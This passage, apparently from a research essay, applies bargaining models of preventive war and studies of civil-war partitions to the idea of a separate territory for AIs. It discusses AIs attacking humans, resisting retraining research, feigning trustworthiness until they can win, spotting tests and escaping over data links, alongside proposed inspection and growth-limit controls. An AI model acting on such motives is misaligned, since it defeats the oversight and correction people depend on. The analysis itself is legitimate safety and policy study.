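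The oil evidence probably understates this last danger, because dictators in oil states have still needed soldiers to obey them and engineers to keep the wells running, and either group could refuse. It may overstate the danger for countries that are already rich democracies, since much of it comes from autocracies that used oil to survive. Rich democracies could copy one safeguard from Norway's budget while wages are still a large part of the economy. Nearly three quarters of Norwegian state spending comes from sources other than the fund, mainly taxes on people and businesses outside the oil industry, so the government cannot pay its bills without those taxes.

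## Does separation reduce conflict or only delay it?

A settlement that gives AIs their own domain could fail because each side's strength may change after both have accepted the terms. Chad, for example, kept its agreement with the World Bank only as long as it needed the Bank. The one-round bargaining model explains why humans and AIs would usually prefer a deal to a war today, but explaining why they might fight anyway requires a second round, in which their relative strength can change.

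### Fighting now to avoid being weaker later

Goldstein explains how power shifts can lead to preventive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. He cites Germany, which some scholars think went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger, and Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing a weapon. He describes how this could happen between humans and AIs over two rounds of bargaining but gives no numbers. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

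Humans and AIs divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round destroys 20% of each pot, and the winner takes the remaining 1.6. If humans have a 90% chance of winning now, war is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to them and 0.16 to the AIs.

If there is no war, the most humans can get in the first round is the whole pot. By the second round, their chance of winning has changed to h. The AIs could then get 0.8(1 − h) by fighting, so they will accept no less than that. Over both rounds, peace gives humans at most

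2 − 0.8(1 − h).

This is at least 1.44 only if h is at least 0.3. Humans who expect their chance of winning to fall from 90% to below 30% therefore do better by attacking immediately.

Suppose humans expect it to fall to 10%. Peace would give them at most 1.28 and the AIs at least 0.72. Both sides would do better than in a war if humans got 1.6 and the AIs got 0.4. But the AIs would have to accept 0.4 in the second round, when they could fight for 0.72. The AIs can't hand over the second pot in advance, and humans have no reason to believe a promise to do so later.

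The result depends heavily on how destructive a war would be.

| Share of both pots that war destroys | Humans' expected gain from attacking now | Lowest h at which peace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 0 (peace always holds) |

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, care only about their average result, and value the second round as much as the first. It also assumes that the pots don't depend on what AIs produce, that a victory is permanent, and that the future lasts one more round. A longer future makes peace harder. If nine rounds followed the power shift and war destroyed the same share of every remaining pot, h would have to be at least 0.61 in the 20% case and at least 0.15 even in the 40% case.

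Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, because rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. Suppose there are ten rounds, each with a pot worth 1, and war destroys 20% of whatever is left. If humans' chance of winning falls by ten percentage points a round, from 90% in the first to 10% in the ninth, they can get up to 7.6 from peace and expect 7.2 from attacking at once. If it drops to 10% straight after the first round, they can get at most 3.5 from peace but still expect 7.2 from attacking at once. In the gradual case, humans have already collected several pots by the time the AIs are strong enough to demand much. A sudden jump would also leave humans less time to find allies or negotiate.

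A separate domain could change both the odds in a war and the damage it does. In a domain with its own chip factories and plentiful power, AIs might grow faster, which would lower h. If war destroys 20% of everything, a domain that cut h from 0.4 to 0.2 would turn peace into war. Separation could also make war less destructive. Humans who attack the AIs that run their hospitals and banks lose those services, but they would lose little by attacking AIs that live in orbit and supply them with nothing. With h at 0.4, peace holds if war destroys 20% of everything but fails if it destroys 10%.

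Humans can still shut down most AI systems easily and with little loss. If they were certain to win and would lose only 1% of both pots, they would keep the peace only if h were at least 0.98. "Attacking" at that stage could simply mean refusing to build the AIs' territory. People who expect a large power shift therefore have the most reason to object before the territory exists, which is awkward for anyone planning one.

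### Do partitions keep the peace after civil wars?

In North America, boundaries kept moving as the settlers grew stronger, but a handful of colonial cases are too few to tell how often separation fails. Political scientists have more data on countries that split after a civil war.

*Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (Kaufmann, 1996) makes the best-known argument for separating warring ethnic groups. Kaufmann argued that ethnic civil wars end stably only when the groups live apart in areas they can defend. Fighting hardens ethnic identities until appeals to members of the other group fail. Where the groups live side by side, each also faces a security dilemma, because its preparations for defence look to the other like preparations for attack. A village that buys rifles to protect itself frightens the next village, and whichever waits to attack may be overrun. Kaufmann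 accepted that moving whole populations is a harsh remedy, and in *When All Else Fails* (1998) he recommended separation only in the most extreme cases.

In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, Sambanis (2000) examined 125 civil wars since 1944, 21 of which led to a partition. He found that war came back about as often after partition as without it.

| Time since the war | War returned after a partition | War returned without one |
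|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 of 21 (24%) | 27 of 104 (26%) |
| 5 years | 5 of 19 (26%) | 24 of 95 (25%) |
| 10 years | 5 of 11 (45%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

Any of these gaps could easily be due to chance. Eight of the 27 failures in the first row were wars that had never stopped. Excluding them lowers that row's failure rate from 26% to 20%, which makes partition look slightly worse by comparison.

Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, objected that researchers were grouping together arrangements that work differently. After a war over a separate nation, the territory may become an independent state, run itself behind a ceasefire line without recognition, get autonomy inside the old state, or return to central rule. Chapman and Roeder expected independence to be the safest because it leaves the two sides with the fewest decisions to make together. It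 also removes easy ways of putting pressure on the other side. After the Soviet Union broke up, leaders in Moscow found it much harder to stage protests in Vilnius, and Lithuanian leaders could no longer block decisions in Moscow. Only harder steps remained, such as a blockade or an invasion.

They expected autonomy to be the most dangerous arrangement, because both governments keep vetoes, tax money and crowds that they can use against each other. If they are right, most proposals for AI carry this danger, because they would create a special zone inside a host state, which is a form of autonomy.

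Of the 72 wars in the data, only seven ended in full independence. In six of those, the parties avoided renewed violence for at least two years. Independence was the only arrangement with a statistically significant advantage over central rule.

*What's in a Line?* (Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2009) reproduced this result exactly, then changed Chapman and Roeder's choices one at a time. Chapman and Roeder had counted any renewed violence as a failure. When only a return to war counted, the estimated effect of independence fell by almost half and was no longer significant. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also judged that only 39 of the 72 wars were fought over self-determination, and the effect wasn't significant among those 39 either.

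Changing the date of Croatia's partition cut the estimated effect by 44%. Croatia fought for independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, then fought Serbs in its Krajina region who wanted to secede. Chapman and Roeder dated the partition to 1995, after the second war, so they counted Croatia as a success. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl dated it to 1991, which makes the second war a failure of partition. The 1991 date fits the record better, since other governments had recognised Croatia by early 1992. Whether the second war counts as a "return" to war is more debatable, because the main parties had changed.

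With so few cases, chance could explain much of the original result. War resumed in 16 of Chapman and Roeder's 72 cases. If it resumed at that rate regardless of the type of settlement, a group of seven cases would have no more than one return to war about half the time.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then built their own list of 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999, with 12 partitions on a strict definition and up to 22 on a looser one. Partition made no significant difference to whether war returned within two years. Higher incomes and faster growth after the war did reduce the risk.

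None of these studies can easily separate the effect of partition from the reasons for it. Partitions have followed bloodier wars, which might make a new war more likely, and have occurred in richer countries, where a new war is less likely. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl tried to correct for this by matching each partition with similar wars that ended without one. On their strict list, peace was 33 percentage points less likely to last after a partition. With the same method and Chapman and Roeder's data, it was 29 points more likely to last. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and matching can't correct for unrecorded differences.

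Individual cases have the same problem. Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought since 1971, but India lies between them. Cyprus has had no war since 1974, but Turkey's army is far stronger than the Cypriot forces. In both cases, something other than political separation could have kept the peace.

Supporters of partition can reply that most real partitions were incomplete. Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, found that outcomes depended on how completely the groups had been separated. But Johnson compared partitions only with other partitions, so his findings can't show whether complete partition works better than no partition. Eritrea and Ethiopia had separated almost completely when they went to war over their border in 1998.

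On the evidence so far, partition has no reliable effect on whether war returns. It may still help in some places, but the samples are too small to show which ones.

A partition that brings peace to one country might still cause violence in others. Fearon, in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004), warned that if outside powers support a new state only after enough bloodshed, other movements learn to use violence. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl consider Kosovo's rebellion a plausible example, because its leaders had seen Croatia and Bosnia win recognition, but they describe the wider effect as mostly theoretical. The warning could apply more strongly to AIs, because if humans granted a territory to one group of AIs only after it had attacked them, later systems could learn about it from their training data. Humans who wanted to grant a territory would do better to grant it before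 any attack.

### Empty strips and Swiss mountains

The design of a border may matter more than its existence. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied how long ceasefires lasted after wars between states since 1946. They lasted longer when the agreement created a demilitarised zone, brought in peacekeepers or an outside guarantor, or set up a joint commission to settle disputes, even after she accounted for how destructive the war had been, how decisively one side had won, and each side's strength.

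A demilitarised zone is a strip of land that both armies agree to stay out of. Korea's is about 4 km wide and has separated the two sides since 1953. The gap makes accidental clashes between patrols less likely, and an attacking army has to cross open ground, which gives the other side some warning. Enemies who already wanted peace may have been more willing to accept such zones, and Fortna's controls probably don't remove this selection problem entirely. But her finding fits the bargaining model well, because a zone reduces the advantage of striking first without requiring either side to trust the other.

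An enforced delay would be the equivalent of an empty strip for AIs. Inspectors could hold every file leaving an AI domain on an isolated computer for 24 hours while they check it. Accidents would spread more slowly, and any direct connection that bypassed the computer would be as clear a violation as a tank in the Korean zone. The delay would rule out some services, such as live medical advice, and would have no effect on AIs that were already outside the domain.

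*Good Fences*, a 2014 study by Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues, makes a broader case for boundaries by examining why Switzerland is peaceful although its people speak different languages and belong to different churches. Their theory predicts violence where groups live in patches large enough for a group to impose its own rules in public places but too small to keep it apart from its neighbours. Populations that are either well mixed or well separated should be peaceful.

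They mapped the groups and the boundaries between them, such as lakes, mountain ranges and the borders of cantons, Switzerland's self-governing regions. Almost everywhere, these boundaries or the pattern of settlement kept the predicted level of violence low. The exception was an area in the northwest, where a mountain range with many gaps separates French speakers from German speakers. Separatists had in fact carried out arson and bombings there, and the Swiss created a new canton in the area, Jura, in 1979. A similar analysis of the former Yugoslavia found that peace had lasted in some areas where political borders matched the boundaries between groups.

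The Swiss result is striking, but it rests on one violent area in one rich country. Most of the boundaries in the study already existed in 1847, and they did not prevent a short civil war between Catholic cantons and the rest of the country. Since 1848 the cantons have shared a federal government, an army, courts and one market, any of which might explain the peace just as well as the mountains do.

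Switzerland also complicates Chapman and Roeder's warning about autonomy, because its cantons are autonomous and have been peaceful for more than 170 years. This may be because Chapman and Roeder studied places that had just had a civil war, usually much bloodier than Switzerland's. An AI domain that humans set up before any fighting would be closer to the Swiss case in this respect. People on either side of the borders in *Good Fences* kept trading with one another, so the study is not evidence for a sealed border.

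### A population that can copy itself

All the studies of partition left out countries that had split up peacefully, such as Czechoslovakia in 1993 and Singapore's separation from Malaysia in 1965. They measured whether partition resolves an existing conflict, while a separate domain for AIs would be meant to prevent one. The peaceful splits may not be a better guide, because their governments had agreed to part and the risk of war was already low.

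Whether separation comes before or after a war also affects the bargaining. Sambanis points out that a war should show each side how strong the other is, so a partition after a war can start from rough agreement about who would win the next one. Humans and AIs that separated without fighting would lack that evidence of each other's strength.

Unlike people, AIs can also leave copies behind when they move to a territory. Kaufmann's remedy requires nearly everyone to be on their own side of the border, which may be impossible to verify for software. Even full separation wouldn't remove the easy forms of pressure that Chapman and Roeder worried about, because a cyberattack works just as well from a distance.

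Growth is a more serious problem. Ethnic groups rarely change much in relative size within a decade. *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War* (Johnson 2010) treats the postwar balance of power as one of the things peace depends on. That balance can change quickly between states too, but an AI population that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. In practice it would run out of chips long before that, so the supply of chips and electricity would limit the AIs' strength more than the number of individual systems would.

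Some of the risks of partitioning a country would apply almost unchanged to separating AIs from humans. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl note that partition can start new fights inside each half. Ireland had a civil war in 1922 over the treaty that had given it self-government. AIs might likewise fight over who controlled their territory or whether to accept the border, and humans could disagree just as bitterly about having given them the territory. If the AIs that accepted the border lost, humans would face neighbours who had never agreed to it.

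The largest gap may be the lack of an outside power to enforce a settlement. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Civil-war talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed otherwise. A foreign government might guarantee a deal between one country and the AIs it hosts, as Romer wanted for charter cities. But no government could be neutral in a conflict between AIs and humanity as a whole, and humans would have little reason to trust other AI systems as guarantors.

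### When is delay worth having?

Even if separation can't be relied on to prevent a war, it might be worth having because it postpones one. Suppose a second-round war is certain in the two-round example. Humans take the first pot and then fight for the second, which gives them 1 + 0.8h. That is more than the 1.44 they would expect from attacking now if h is above 0.55. So even a peace that is sure to fail can be worth having, as long as humans don't become much weaker while it lasts.

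The case for waiting is stronger if humans can use the time to remove the cause of the conflict. Suppose research during the first round might find a way to give AIs goals that no longer clash with human ones. If the research fails, the two sides make the best deal they can in the second round.

| What follows the first round | Lowest h at which waiting is at least as good as attacking |
|---|---|
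| Certain war | 0.55 |
| A deal | 0.30 |
| A 15% chance that research ends the conflict, otherwise a deal | 0.18 |
| A 30% chance that research ends the conflict, otherwise a deal | 0 |

In the last case, waiting is the better choice however strong the AIs become. That is a powerful argument for delay, but it depends on a probability nobody knows and on humans actually doing the research. A quiet border might make the problem feel less urgent, so governments might spend less on it.

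AIs may have reason to fear this research. If humans solve the problem by retraining or replacing AIs, the existing AIs would not get what they wanted, so success would shift power against them. With h at 0.1, the AIs in the example would prefer to attack in the first round only if they thought the research had more than about a 78% chance of succeeding. Humans could reduce the danger by giving the AIs part of the first pot. But humans might also be tempted to hide how well the research was going, which would make it harder for the two sides to deal honestly with each other.

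A delay could also improve measurement by giving people time to develop the tests and war games that Goldstein recommends, which take years. But this benefit could disappear if inspectors cannot enter the territory.

Ten years of kept agreements would not be enough to show that an AI can be trusted, because an AI that was waiting until it could win would also keep them. The record is convincing only if it includes occasions when the AI would have gained by cheating and believed it could get away with it. Humans can create such occasions in tests, although a capable AI may recognise the tests. AIs have the same difficulty in judging humans, whose promises are easiest to keep while humans are still the stronger side.

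Delay is likely to favor the AIs, because the side that grows faster gains more from each year of it. The British Parliament took 85 years to take over from the East India Company. A human institution that reacted to AIs about that slowly would lose its advantage before it had decided what to do. A fixed period of delay therefore seems safer than an open-ended one. A government could agree to a small domain for five years and allow it to expand only if researchers had met targets that everyone had accepted beforehand, such as reliably detecting hidden goals in test systems.

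Delay is much safer in a sandbox meant to contain accidents than in a separation meant to keep peace with a rival. The sandbox's agents work for human owners, so no opponent is using the time to prepare. Each month of separation produces more reports of faults that engineers can fix. The main drawback is losing the useful work that the agents could have done outside.

### Conditions that conflict with one another

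A lasting separation would probably need limits on how fast AIs grow, inspectors who can check those limits, large losses for AIs that leave the domain, and continuing trade across its border. Growth limits keep h from falling. Inspection makes the limits believable and reduces disagreement about who would win a conflict. The prospect of these losses gives AIs a stake in their own domain.

Trade gives both sides more to lose from war. In the two-round example, suppose trade with AIs would double the second pot, and a human victory in the first round would end that trade. In the 20% case, humans would then prefer peace as long as h was at least 0.03, compared with 0.30 without the extra wealth. The AIs would also have more to gain by waiting. This fits the research linking trade with peace between states, but the doubling is an assumption, and the benefit disappears if the border stops most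 trade.

The trouble is that meeting one condition can make another harder to meet.

| Conditions | How they conflict | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited growth and trade | AIs earn money that they can't spend on more computing, so trade is worth less to them | Letting them buy things that add little to their power |
| Inspection and the AIs' safety | Inspectors who count chips also learn where to aim | Sensors that report total computing power without its location |
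| Costly exit and the AIs' safety | Without copies elsewhere, one surprise attack could destroy them all | Inactive backups that an independent body holds |
| Costly exit and trade | Every data link that carries goods could carry an escaping AI | Delays and checks on outgoing files |

Each remedy has a drawback. Independent backups would weaken humans' threat to destroy the territory. Sensors that don't reveal locations are less reliable than people who can walk through the building. AIs that could buy only harmless things might save their money until the rules changed.

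Limits on growth are the hardest to agree on. Goldstein points out that AIs with almost any goal would want to improve themselves, because greater ability would help them achieve it. Allowing half the improvement would still allow half the shift in power, so a compromise wouldn't settle the dispute. Humans could offer AIs secure property or a guaranteed supply of computing time in return for accepting limits, but this raises the same problem of trust as paying them to accept an off switch.

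If humans could secure only one of these conditions, the growth limit would be the best choice in the two-round example. Keeping h above 0.58 would preserve peace in every row of the first table, even if war destroyed only 10% of everything. Trade gives weaker protection because it works only while each side needs what the other sells. But the growth limit is also the condition the AIs would have most reason to refuse, and humans would have to impose it while they were still strong enough.
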